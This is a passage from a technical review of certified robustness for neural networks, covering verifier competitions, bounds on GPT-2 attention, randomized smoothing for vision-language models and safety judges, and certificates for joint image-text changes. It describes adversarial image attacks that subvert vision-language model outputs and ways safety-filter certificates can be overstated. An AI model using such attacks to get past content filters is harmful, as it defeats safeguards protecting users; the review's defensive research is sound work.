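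Some researchers avoid bound propagation. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every possible text, and the number of texts grows exponentially with length. They approximate a one-layer transformer by an automaton, a simpler kind of machine for which checking algorithms exist. But their construction fills in a table with a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length, so the table grows exponentially too. They also argue against imposing one global limit on how much a model's output can change with its input, because such limits compound across layers and a model trained to respect them cannot focus its attention sharply.

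### How much the 2026 verifiers could prove

Kaulen and colleagues report that seven tools finished the 2025 competition, whose main track had 16 benchmarks. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions in total and an average time limit of about 140 seconds per question. α,β-CROWN won both years, solving 3,164 questions (94 percent) in 2026. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entry that searched for counterexamples and then applied CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching, solved 1,551 (46 percent).

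The 94 percent combines 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, so the winner proved 59 percent of the properties. Almost a third of the properties came from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters and take as input 30 numbers that summarise a sentence. Without safeNLP, the 94 percent falls to 91 percent. Of the 1,080 safeNLP properties, 662 were false. A counterexample there may be a vector that no sentence produces, as with the boxes that Kezins and colleagues drew inside guardrail classifiers.

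A property reported as proved may not have been proved, because the organisers accept a claim that it holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entry, SobolBox, declared 204 properties true based on sampled outputs, although its own description calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". Eight tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Users would then no longer have to trust the verifier or the AI that wrote it.

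On the benchmark of small vision transformers, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. ACT reported proving all 200, but it solved only 49 of 200 questions about ordinary image networks and gave ten bad answers elsewhere. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases in which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. 123 is the safer count of proven properties until someone checks ACT's proofs.

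Better tests would use networks for which the correct verdict is already known. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes attention networks built so that no allowed change can alter which score is highest, and the output cannot move far enough to change the class. These networks would reveal a verifier whose bounds are too loose or that reports false counterexamples, but not one that always answers "robust". Catching that fault requires networks with hidden counterexamples, and the 2026 benchmark of that kind includes no attention networks.

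The competition also had one benchmark labelled multimodal, with 50 questions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found a counterexample for every question, so the benchmark yielded no proof of safety.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ comes out as 0 while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ comes out as 1. Two programs that add the same terms in different orders can therefore get different results from the same network.

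Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance. But a property could hold for the exact input set and fail for a slightly larger one, so a proof and a counterexample to the same property could both count as correct.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the stated limits exactly, and the organisers compute its output with one fixed version of the reference software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still earns full points, but the result can't be used against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the reference software rounds too.

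To certify a deployed model, either the bounds must include every rounding error or the proven margin must exceed any error the deployed hardware can introduce. PyRAT's developers say the French verifier's bounds include every rounding error on ordinary processors. A proof about 32-bit weights also doesn't cover a copy compressed to 8 bits to save memory.

### Why parameter counts mislead

In 2026 the winner proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 properties of vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The table gives the winner's results on these and three other benchmarks.

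| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Allowed change | Questions | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of flight conditions | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | every value by 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | every value by 1/255 to 15/255 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | camera moves about 0.01 mm or turns 0.00025° | 100 | 93 | 6 |
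| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | from one pixel to all values | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The difficulty depends much more on how many nonlinear steps remain unsettled. If a ReLU's input is positive for every image in the set, or negative for every image, the ReLU is settled, meaning it is linear over that set and needs neither approximation nor splitting. A change to one pixel can leave most of VGG16's neurons settled, however many weights connect them. Relusplitter, another of the benchmarks, isolates this effect by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but has more unsettled neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. In a vision transformer, products and softmax never become linear in this way, and the vision transformer benchmark also lets all 3,072 inputs vary.

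The two scores are not directly comparable either. The vision transformer benchmark leaves out images that simple bounds can verify, so its score of 123 out of 200 is for the harder cases. Its networks are also shallow and narrow, and they use a normalisation that is easier to verify than the usual one.

The traffic-sign networks restrict most of their weights and signals to +1 or −1. No tool proved anything about them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 questions. The indoor-object result looks much better, but the camera movements it covers are smaller than any robot's vibrations.

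Developers can train a network to keep its bounds tight, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list such a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It labels 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and for 66.0 percent the label is both correct and provably stable when every colour value may change by up to 2/255. With changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design reaches only 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Making the 2/255 network wider raised its accuracy to 85.4 percent but lowered the provable share to 60.3 percent. The verifier also reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14.3 percent of images, up from 6.6 percent.

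### Memory

Memory also limits verification, because standard verifiers keep all the network's weights and bound coefficients on one GPU. The June 2026 multi-GPU paper tested two ways of spreading this data across two GPUs.

The more aggressive method divides both the weights and the coefficients. It cut peak memory for a very wide network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But for deeper networks, it had to use plain intervals in some places. In a six-layer network, this moved the bounds by about 750 to 790 units, which left them sound but useless.

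The other way divides only the stored weights among the GPUs and reassembles each layer when the calculation needs it. It gave exactly the same bounds as one GPU and lowered peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks. But it saved almost no memory in branch and bound, because the verifier keeps a separate set of optimised slopes for every case it is working on. One small network had 1.5 megabytes of weights and about 1.5 gigabytes of slopes, and a vision transformer with 0.3 megabytes of weights needed about a gigabyte. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* therefore names dividing the slopes as the next step.

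### Bounds for small language models

Zhang and colleagues apply a different kind of bound to pretrained language models. They keep a product as a polynomial in the original variables, so that $(1+x)(1-x)$ stays $1 - x^2$, rather than enclosing it between straight lines. Every product multiplies the number of terms, so a layer-by-layer calculation soon becomes unmanageable. For deeper layers, they therefore treat all the earlier layers as one function, approximate it using its slope at the original input, and add a remainder to cover the error.

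The experiments used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). They tested whether an attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) would still give its largest weight to the same token when each number in each token's vector could shift by a small $\epsilon$. An attack search, which looks for shifts that change that token, gave an upper limit on how often it could stay the same.

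| Model and layer | $\epsilon$ | Certified | Ceiling from attacks | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% |

They also tried to certify that the next token predicted by the full GPT-2 small model would not change. They succeeded for 45 of 50 inputs when they considered only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when they considered the whole vocabulary.

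Zhang and colleagues describe all these results as sound, but only the first-layer results rest entirely on formulas. Beyond the first layer, they estimate the remainder from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A sample can miss the worst case, and no theorem guarantees that the safety factor makes up for it. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, which is good evidence but not a proof. On the strict definition, their largest model with a sound bound is GPT-2 small, and the bound covers attention in one layer. The boxes that Kezins and colleagues tested in an 8-billion-parameter classifier covered only its last layer.

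The values of $\epsilon$ are also tiny. A shift of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantee does not cover changing a single word. This kind of guarantee would suit images better, because an encoder's features can change by any small amount when the picture does. But it would first require a bound on the encoder's output, and full-size encoders are far larger than the networks in the competition's benchmarks. The image encoder in the widely used CLIP ViT-L/14 has about 300 million parameters, some 4,000 times as many as the vision transformers in the table.

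### Proofs that start from an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what the parts of a network do, usually by studying examples. Researchers can use bounds to test whether such findings hold under small changes. Earlier researchers had labelled two first-layer heads of GPT-2 small as detectors of repeated words, and the label fit both heads on the original prompts. For changes of up to $\epsilon = 0.0005$, Zhang and colleagues could prove that one head kept its focus on all 60 test prompts, but the other on only one.

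An explanation of how a model works can also shorten a proof about it. Suppose a small transformer should return the largest of $k$ numbers, each with 64 possible values. Running it on every input would prove its accuracy, but the number of inputs rises from 17 million at $k = 4$ to about $10^{36}$ at $k = 20$. If an analyst knows how the model finds the largest number, a proof can treat many inputs together. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) traces this line of work, known as compact proofs, from such models to ones that add numbers on a clock face or carry out related algebraic operations. More detailed explanations gave better bounds. These proofs cover all of a model's inputs, not just a small region around one example. But so far people have had to write them by hand, which the paper identifies as the main obstacle to larger models. It proposes deriving the proofs from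 features that a second network extracts automatically.

Two other projects make narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extracts the part of a transformer responsible for one task and uses a solver to check statements about it over a finite list of inputs and a few candidate answers. *BlockCert* (2025) attaches a certificate to each block of a reverse-engineered transformer, then combines these into one for the whole model. The combined certificate summarises how closely the reassembled blocks reproduce the original model's behaviour on replayed inputs, so it is closer to a measurement than to a proof covering a set of inputs.

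### The distance to models with billions of parameters

An 8-billion-parameter model is about 65 times the size of GPT-2 small, but that ratio understates how much harder it would be to test. The second-layer tests on GPT-2 used inputs of eight tokens, so attention compared 64 pairs. The encoder-free model that Diao and colleagues describe uses one token per 32-by-32-pixel square, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes nearly 1,000 tokens and almost a million pairs. Testing time also rises steeply with model size. A second-layer test took 22 seconds per input on GPT-2 small and 45 minutes on GPT-2 medium, which is less than three times as large.

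Certifying a written answer is harder still, because the model runs once for every token and each choice becomes part of the next input. If each step had a 90 percent chance of being certifiable, independently of the others, every step of a 100-token answer would be certifiable only about three times in 100,000. Real steps are not independent, and many are easy to predict, so the true figure would be higher. Safety also does not require proof that the wording never changes, but a weaker requirement would bring back the problem of defining harm.

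Faster hardware would shorten the running time but not tighten the bounds. CROWN finished on the second of GPT-2 small's twelve layers but could certify almost nothing there.

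## Randomized smoothing for models that see and write

Bound propagation is hard to apply to large networks because it has to track every number through every layer. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs. It runs the model on many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't much change how often each answer comes up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated exactly how much it can. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

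### From a vote to a radius

Let $f$ be any classifier. Its smoothed version $g$ returns the answer that $f$ is most likely to give when each colour value of the image receives independent noise from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose the stop-or-go model answers stop on noisy copies of $x$ with probability $p > 1/2$, and an attacker adds a change $\delta$. Of all the classifiers with that same $p$, which one would answer stop least often on noisy copies of $x+\delta$? Moving the cloud of copies by $\delta$ makes points far along the direction of $\delta$ more likely and points behind it less likely. The worst classifier therefore answers go on exactly the points farthest along $\delta$, and its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to $\delta$. Only the noise in that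 one direction matters, and it follows a single bell curve. The classifier answers stop while this noise is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. After the move, the probability of stop is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

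If 84 percent of noisy copies produce "stop", the certified radius is about $\sigma$, and at 97.7 percent it is about $2\sigma$. The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which may even be random, so it also covers language models that choose their words partly at random. Cohen and colleagues also proved that this is the largest radius that can be certified from $p$ alone, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same $p$ would switch its answer.

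Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network. The certification procedure uses a small batch of noisy copies (100 in the original experiments) to guess the majority answer. It then counts how often that answer appears in a larger, fresh batch of $n$ copies and takes the one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit on $p$. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Suppose all of 10,000 copies produce stop, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and an error level of 0.001. Then

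$$\underline{p} = 0.001^{1/10{,}000} = 0.99931, \qquad R = 0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.99931) \approx 0.5 \times 3.20 = 1.6.$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An $\ell_2$ change of 1.6 spread evenly over them alters each value by $1.6/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0041$, or about one of the 255 brightness steps. An attacker who concentrated the change could take at most two values from 0 to 1. The sticker that covers one percent of a 1,000-by-1,000 picture has an $\ell_2$ distance of 173, more than a hundred times the limit of 1.6.

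### Noise, accuracy and image size

More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues trained several ImageNet classifiers on noisy photographs and reported the best noise level for each radius:

| $\sigma$ | $\ell_2$ radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
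| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reported that training on attacked images as well as noisy ones raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49 to 56 percent.

The training matters because noisy copies look very different from ordinary photographs. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise in a 224-by-224 image has an $\ell_2$ length of about 194, some 120 times the radius of 1.6. A model not trained on such images may perform badly on them, but retraining a large pretrained vision-language model is expensive.

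Gaussian smoothing protects poorly against faint changes to every pixel, which many attacks on vision-language models use. An attack that may change every value by up to 16/255, a common limit in this research, can reach an $\ell_2$ distance of 24 in a 224-by-224 image. Even with 10,000 unanimous votes, certifying that distance would require a $\sigma$ of about 7.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That is too much noise for a model to recognise the image. Better analysis of the same votes can't increase the certified radius, because it is already the best possible.

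Cohen and colleagues address a related worry, that a fixed radius means less in a larger image, by pointing out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, a model can average blocks of 16 pixels and cut the noise to a quarter. It can then handle four times the $\sigma$, and the radius grows fourfold. But the square root of the number of values also grows fourfold, so higher resolution neither raises nor lowers the evenly spread change, which stays at about one step.

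Other kinds of noise certify regions of other shapes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes noise whose strength varies by direction, which certifies a stretched region instead of a ball. Noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the bell curve, gives an $\ell_1$ certificate (for the sum of the sizes of all the changes) that does not shrink with the square root of the image's dimension. This is an exception to the claim by Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, that certificates for all measures other than $\ell_2$ shrink at that rate and are too small to be useful, though the claim is right for $\ell_\infty$.

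### Sorting written answers into classes

A vision-language model will rarely write the same sentence for two noisy copies of a picture, so if every distinct sentence counted as its own class, almost no input would have a majority answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a judge that processes the model's answers before the vote. In one version, the judge labels each answer harmful or harmless. In another, the model controls a robot with a short list of commands, such as "gripper-open", and the judge only corrects typing errors. In the third and most general version, the judge decides whether a new answer means the same as an earlier one, and each group of equivalent answers becomes a class.

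If the judge is fixed, the model and judge together form an ordinary classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. The instruction stays fixed and only the image receives noise. Certifying against simultaneous changes to text and image requires more than Gaussian noise, and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) is one attempt to do so. The stop-or-go model fits this scheme well because it has only two possible outputs and needs no judge. A driving model that produces a path of 64 points fits only if someone first sorts the paths into classes.

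The third version has a statistical flaw. A Clopper-Pearson limit is valid only for a class chosen before the votes are counted, so Cohen and colleagues guess the majority class from one batch of samples and count its votes in another. Seferis and colleagues choose the class and count its votes in the same batch. With two classes, this at most doubles the error level, from 0.001 to 0.002. With open-ended answers, the classes themselves depend on which sentences happen to come up first. Counting the votes in a fresh batch would fix this with little extra computation.

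The harmful-or-harmless version has a different limitation, which Seferis and colleagues acknowledge: its output is a label, whereas the user wanted an answer. Suppose the system responds with the text from one randomly chosen noisy copy. Inside the certified radius, the theorem promises only that harmless answers outnumber harmful ones, so up to half of the responses could still be harmful. A stronger promise is possible at a shorter distance. The same proof shows that at least 99 percent of answers remain harmless for every change smaller than

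$$R_{99} = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) - \Phi^{-1}(0.99)\big).$$

The next table applies both formulas to unanimous votes, the most favourable case, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and an error level of 0.001.

| Noisy copies, all harmless | Lower limit on $p$ | Radius for a harmless majority | Radius for 99% harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 | 0.44 |
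| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 | 0.74 |

For a content filter, the last column is closer to what people mean by safe.

### How many copies are enough

The number of copies is the main practical obstacle, because a large model may take seconds to write one answer. Seferis and colleagues derived a rule for how much radius a smaller sample gives up. If $p$ lies above 0.7 for most inputs, the average radius from $n$ copies, as a share of the radius from infinitely many, is about

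$$1 - \frac{1.64\,z}{\sqrt{n}},$$

with $z \approx 3.29$ at an error level of 0.001. For 100 copies this predicts 49 percent of the radius from 10,000. The rule is useful for planning and for giving up early on hopeless cases, but it is only an approximation. By the paper's own formula, the 1.64 should be about 1.3 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.8 when $p$ is 0.999. This doesn't weaken the certificate, which still uses the Clopper-Pearson limit.

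They tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, using 40 harmful requests from earlier work on attacks through images. Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model, served as judge. With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60 percent of the radius from 1,000 copies and half of the radius from 10,000. Reducing the number of copies from 10,000 to 100 lowered the share of requests certified at a given radius by about 15 percent. Some requests could not be certified at any sample size. For one of them, the model mostly gave harmful answers, so there was no harmless majority to certify. The rule also held with two other noise levels, with Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) in place of LLaVA, and with images chosen to match the harmful requests.

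Seferis and colleagues say this reduces the number of copies by two to three orders of magnitude with minimal loss. But losing half the radius is substantial when the full radius is about one brightness step per value, and 100 copies can never support a 99 percent claim.

The copies do not depend on one another, so a machine can shorten the wait by processing them in parallel. On four A100 graphics processors, a batch of up to about 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, roughly as long as a single answer. A hundred copies took 2.8 seconds, and a thousand took about 38. Parallel processing does not reduce the total computation, however, and a company whose processors are already busy with other users' requests would have to take processor time from those requests for every copy.

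### When the judge errs mostly one way

A certificate about harm itself, rather than about the judge's labels, has to allow for the judge's mistakes. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge calls a noisy copy's answer harmless, and $p$ the probability that the answer really is harmless. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge is wrong with probability $\epsilon$ whichever kind of answer it sees. Then $q = p(1-\epsilon) + (1-p)\epsilon$, and so

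$$p = \frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

Equal errors in both directions pull the observed share towards one half, so a true majority is always larger than the observed one. From this they conclude that the radius calculated from $q$ is safe without correction for any error rate below one half.

The correction increases with $\epsilon$, so it is valid only if the judge makes that many errors. Suppose the lower limit on $q$ is 0.85 and the judge errs at most 10 percent of the time. Putting 0.1 into the formula gives $p \ge 0.94$, but if the judge is perfect, $p$ may be only 0.85. A test of the judge usually provides an upper limit on its error rate, and using that limit in the formula can make the certified lower limit on $p$ too high. Leaving out the correction avoids this, provided the judge's two kinds of error have equal rates.

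They are often unequal. Let $m$ again be the share of harmful answers that the judge passes, and $a$ the share of harmless answers that it flags. In general,

$$q = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,m, \qquad p = \frac{q-m}{1-a-m}.$$

Suppose a judge never flags a harmless answer but passes 30 percent of harmful ones, and it labels 60 percent of all answers harmless. The true harmless share is $(0.6-0.3)/(1-0.3)$, or about 43 percent, so the procedure certifies a harmless majority when most answers are harmful. This happens even though the judge's overall error rate is only 17 percent, well below the supposed safe limit of one half. The symmetric correction with $\epsilon = 0.3$ makes the estimate worse, raising it to 75 percent.

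The judge used in *SARSteer* was unequal in the safer direction, since it flagged safe answers far more often than it passed unsafe ones. A formula that is sound in either case ignores false alarms and uses an upper limit $M$ on the miss rate:

$$p \ge \frac{\underline{q}-M}{1-M}.$$

A harmless majority then requires $\underline{q}$ to exceed $(1+M)/2$, which is 0.65 for a judge that misses 30 percent of harmful answers. When the vote is nearly unanimous, the correction reduces the radius only slightly. With 10,000 harmless verdicts and a judge that misses half of all harmful answers, the radius falls from 1.6 to 1.5.

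Justifying $M$ is hard because a smoothing certificate concerns one image and one request, while test suites measure miss rates averaged over many requests. If a model gives much the same harmful answer to every noisy copy, and the judge passes that answer, then $m$ is 1 for this request and the unanimous vote is no evidence of safety. The experiments on LLaVA had this weakness because their judge saw only the answer, so a reply of "yes" to the question about jumping in front of a train would look harmless.

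### Smoothing the features instead

Instead of smoothing the whole model, one can smooth the encoder and certify that the features stay similar. The judge drops out, and for tasks such as matching images to captions, one guarantee about the encoder can serve many uses. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the encoder's output over noisy copies:

$$\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\eta)\big],$$

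where every $f(x+\eta)$ is a vector of length one. They then compare the features of noisy copies with those of the clean image. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, its average over the noise is

$$S(x) = \tfrac12\Big(1 + \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(f(x+\eta), f(x)\big)\big]\Big).$$

An average of this kind obeys the same law as the probability of an answer: if the image moves by $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, then $\Phi^{-1}$ of the average falls by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma$. Turning the result back into a cosine gives

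$$\cos\big(\hat f(x+\delta), f(x)\big) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(x)) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

provided that $\Phi^{-1}(S(x)) > \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma$. The condition keeps the right-hand side positive. The averaged vector $\hat f$ is never longer than one, so dividing by its length can only raise a positive similarity. Xia and colleagues call features protected if the similarity stays at 0.5 or above, which holds up to the radius

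$$R = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(S(x)) - \Phi^{-1}(0.75)\big).$$

If the average cosine under noise is 0.9, $S$ is 0.95, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is 0.49. If the average cosine is 0.5 or less, there is no radius.

Pretrained encoders do badly on this measure because noise disrupts their features. Xia and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and add a small network before and after it. The first, a denoiser with about 10 million parameters, learns to restore the clean picture and its features. The second, a mapper, learns to move the features of the denoised picture closer to the clean ones without changing their overall statistics. The theorem still holds because it applies to any encoder, including one with extra parts. The average radius rose for three encoders, tested with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 10,000 noisy copies of each of 2,500 ImageNet photographs.

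| Encoder | Without the added networks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 |

The gain is large, but a radius of 0.5 on a 224-by-224 image is only a third of one brightness step per value. These radii also come from the estimated $S$, whereas a strict certificate needs a lower confidence limit on $S$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, would subtract about 0.019 from $S$ at 10,000 copies and an error level of 0.001, reducing the radius in the example above from 0.49 to about 0.41. Attack results suggest that the true radius is much larger than the certified one. At an $\ell_2$ distance of 2, the features of CLIP and SigLIP 2 stayed protected against the stronger of two attacks for at least 97 percent of images.

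When a model makes its final decision by comparing cosines, the bound on its features also applies to the decision. The winning class's lead over each rival determines how similar the features must stay, and that threshold replaces the 0.5 in the radius formula. When sorting photographs into 50 ImageNet classes, CLIP with the added networks reached an average radius of 0.82, compared with 0.83 for ordinary smoothing. It labelled 72.6 percent of the images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. This task is much easier than the one Cohen and colleagues set, which had 1,000 classes. The denoiser contributed more than the mapper. CLIP's average radius was 0.34 with neither, 0.62 with the mapper alone and 0.73 with the denoiser alone.

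### From stable features to safe answers

Matching photographs to captions is already much harder to certify than the similarity of their features. On MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 56.1 percent of images. With the added networks and $\sigma = 0.5$, smoothing alone lowered this to 26.8 percent, and only 4.4 percent remained certified against changes of 0.25. At the same noise level and distance, the ImageNet experiment certified similar features for 94.3 percent of photographs. A similarity of 0.5 permits an angle of 60 degrees between features, but many captions resemble one another, so even a small movement of the features can put a different caption first.

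A model that writes produces its answer by passing the image features and the instruction through dozens of nonlinear layers, rather than by comparing cosines. Certifying that the features stay similar therefore guarantees the answer only if we know how far they can move before the answer changes, and computing that distance requires the bound propagation that fails on large transformers. The certification experiments also cover a single vector that summarises the whole image, whereas LLaVA's language model receives hundreds of vectors, one for each patch. Joining these into one long vector would not help much. If there are 576 of equal length, completely reversing one leaves a cosine of 0.997, even if that one represents the patch with the pedestrian.

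Xia and colleagues do not claim a certificate for the written answer, and they call smoothing a whole multimodal model expensive and challenging. For LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, they measured resistance to three published attacks that could change every colour value by up to 16/255. One of these, M-Attack, cut the share of correct LLaVA captions from 92 percent to 1 percent. With smoothing over eight noisy copies, 63 percent were correct under the same attack, and the attacker's success rate in planting a chosen description fell from 93 percent to 3 percent. The improvement is impressive, but the attacks can make changes up to about 50 times the certified radii, so the only evidence for it is these tests, and a better attack might undo it.

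In the same experiments, feature similarity and caption correctness were only loosely related. Under M-Attack, LLaVA with smoothing and LLaVA with FARE, an encoder trained on attacked images, had the same average feature similarity, 0.588, but the smoothed model captioned 63 percent of the images correctly and the FARE model 44 percent. With TeCoA, another such encoder, similarity was higher, at 0.720, but 51 percent of the captions were correct, fewer than with smoothing.

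Perfectly stable features would only preserve the model's answer to the clean picture, even if that answer is dangerous. Jain and colleagues conclude in their survey that certification suits single perception components but still largely doesn't cover how models combine images with text, write answers or follow instructions.

*CeTAD* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes an approach between certifying features and certifying labels. It defines a distance between the intended answer and a malicious one, designed to capture differences in toxicity that cosine similarity misses, and uses a version of smoothing for numerical outputs to limit how much an attack can change that distance. This keeps more information than a harmful-or-harmless vote, but the distance replaces the judge and needs the same validation. The method also adds noise to the model's internal vectors. This directly gives a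 guarantee against changes to those vectors, but a guarantee about pixels also requires a limit on how far a change in the image can move the vectors.

### What a certificate costs, and which model it covers

Users of models like CLIP can define new classes at any time by typing captions, and ordinary smoothing would then have to repeat its 100,000 runs. Because captions do not affect the image's feature vectors, Nirala and colleagues store the vectors of all the noisy copies and compare each new caption with them. This made certification 46 times faster on ImageNet but required more storage. A second version replaces the stored vectors with a bell-curve approximation and runs 137 times faster, but it occasionally reports a radius larger than the true certified one, so its results are estimates. Neither method helps much with a model that writes, because the language model has to process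 every noisy copy again for each new question.

The smoothed model takes a lot of compute even when it doesn't certify a radius, because each answer is a vote over many noisy copies of the input. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one image with 100,000 copies, but 0.15 seconds to predict its class with 100. With 100 copies, the vote was sometimes too close to decide, and the classifier abstained on 12 percent of images. With 10,000, it abstained on 1 percent. An attacker can exploit this by making a change inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to even, so that the system stops answering even though its answer does not flip. A self-driving car would need a safe response to that, such as braking.

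A car would also need a new certificate for every frame. It receives only an image that an attacker may have altered. If the certified radius around that image is larger than the attacker's change, the clean image lies within the radius and would have received the same answer. At ten frames a second and 100 copies per frame, certification takes 1,000 model runs a second. An error level of 0.001 applies to each certificate separately, so the 36,000 frames in an hour could include 36 false certificates on average.

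The certificate covers only the smoothed model, so it does not apply if developers certify with noise and then deploy the faster original model. For example, a model might answer "stop" on every image except one, an altered photograph $x+\delta$, on which it answers "go". Random noise will practically never produce that exact image, so the vote is unanimous at every sample size and the smoothed model correctly answers "stop" everywhere, including at $x+\delta$. The original model still answers "go" there. Seferis and colleagues describe their radius as valid for the original vision-language model, but the theorem establishes it only for the smoothed model.

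## Certifying changes to several inputs at once

The smoothing certificates for vision-language models are computed by adding noise to the image but not the text. Someone who posts a meme or builds a web page can change both, and the combination can be harmful even when neither is harmful on its own. For example, the caption "Look how many people love you", from a research collection of hateful memes, would be kind under a photograph of a birthday party but cruel under one of an empty desert. A safety filter therefore has to judge the image and text together, and its certificate has to cover changes to both. Blaise Delattre and colleagues construct such a certificate in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*.

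### Why two certificates do not add up to one

Certifying the picture with the text fixed, and the text with the picture fixed, does not guarantee safety against an attacker who changes both. Delattre and colleagues show this with a counterexample, which rests on the worst-case argument behind smoothing. That argument assigns each noisy copy of an input a likelihood ratio, which is the copy's probability after the attacker's change divided by its probability before. If we know only what share of the copies a filter flags before the change, the share it flags afterwards is lowest when the flagged copies are the ones with the lowest ratios.

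When text and picture receive independent noise, the ratio of a noisy pair is the text's ratio times the picture's. A low text ratio can therefore make up for a high picture ratio. The counterexample has just two possible tokens, a and b, and a picture in which only one direction matters. The worst filter flags pairs by their product, so its cut-off on the picture differs between a and b, and no pair of separate limits on text and picture can reproduce it. (As printed, the counterexample gives one token a ratio of 1 and the other a much larger ratio. This is impossible, because the ratios can average at most 1 over the original noise, but the argument works once the smaller ratio is below 1.)

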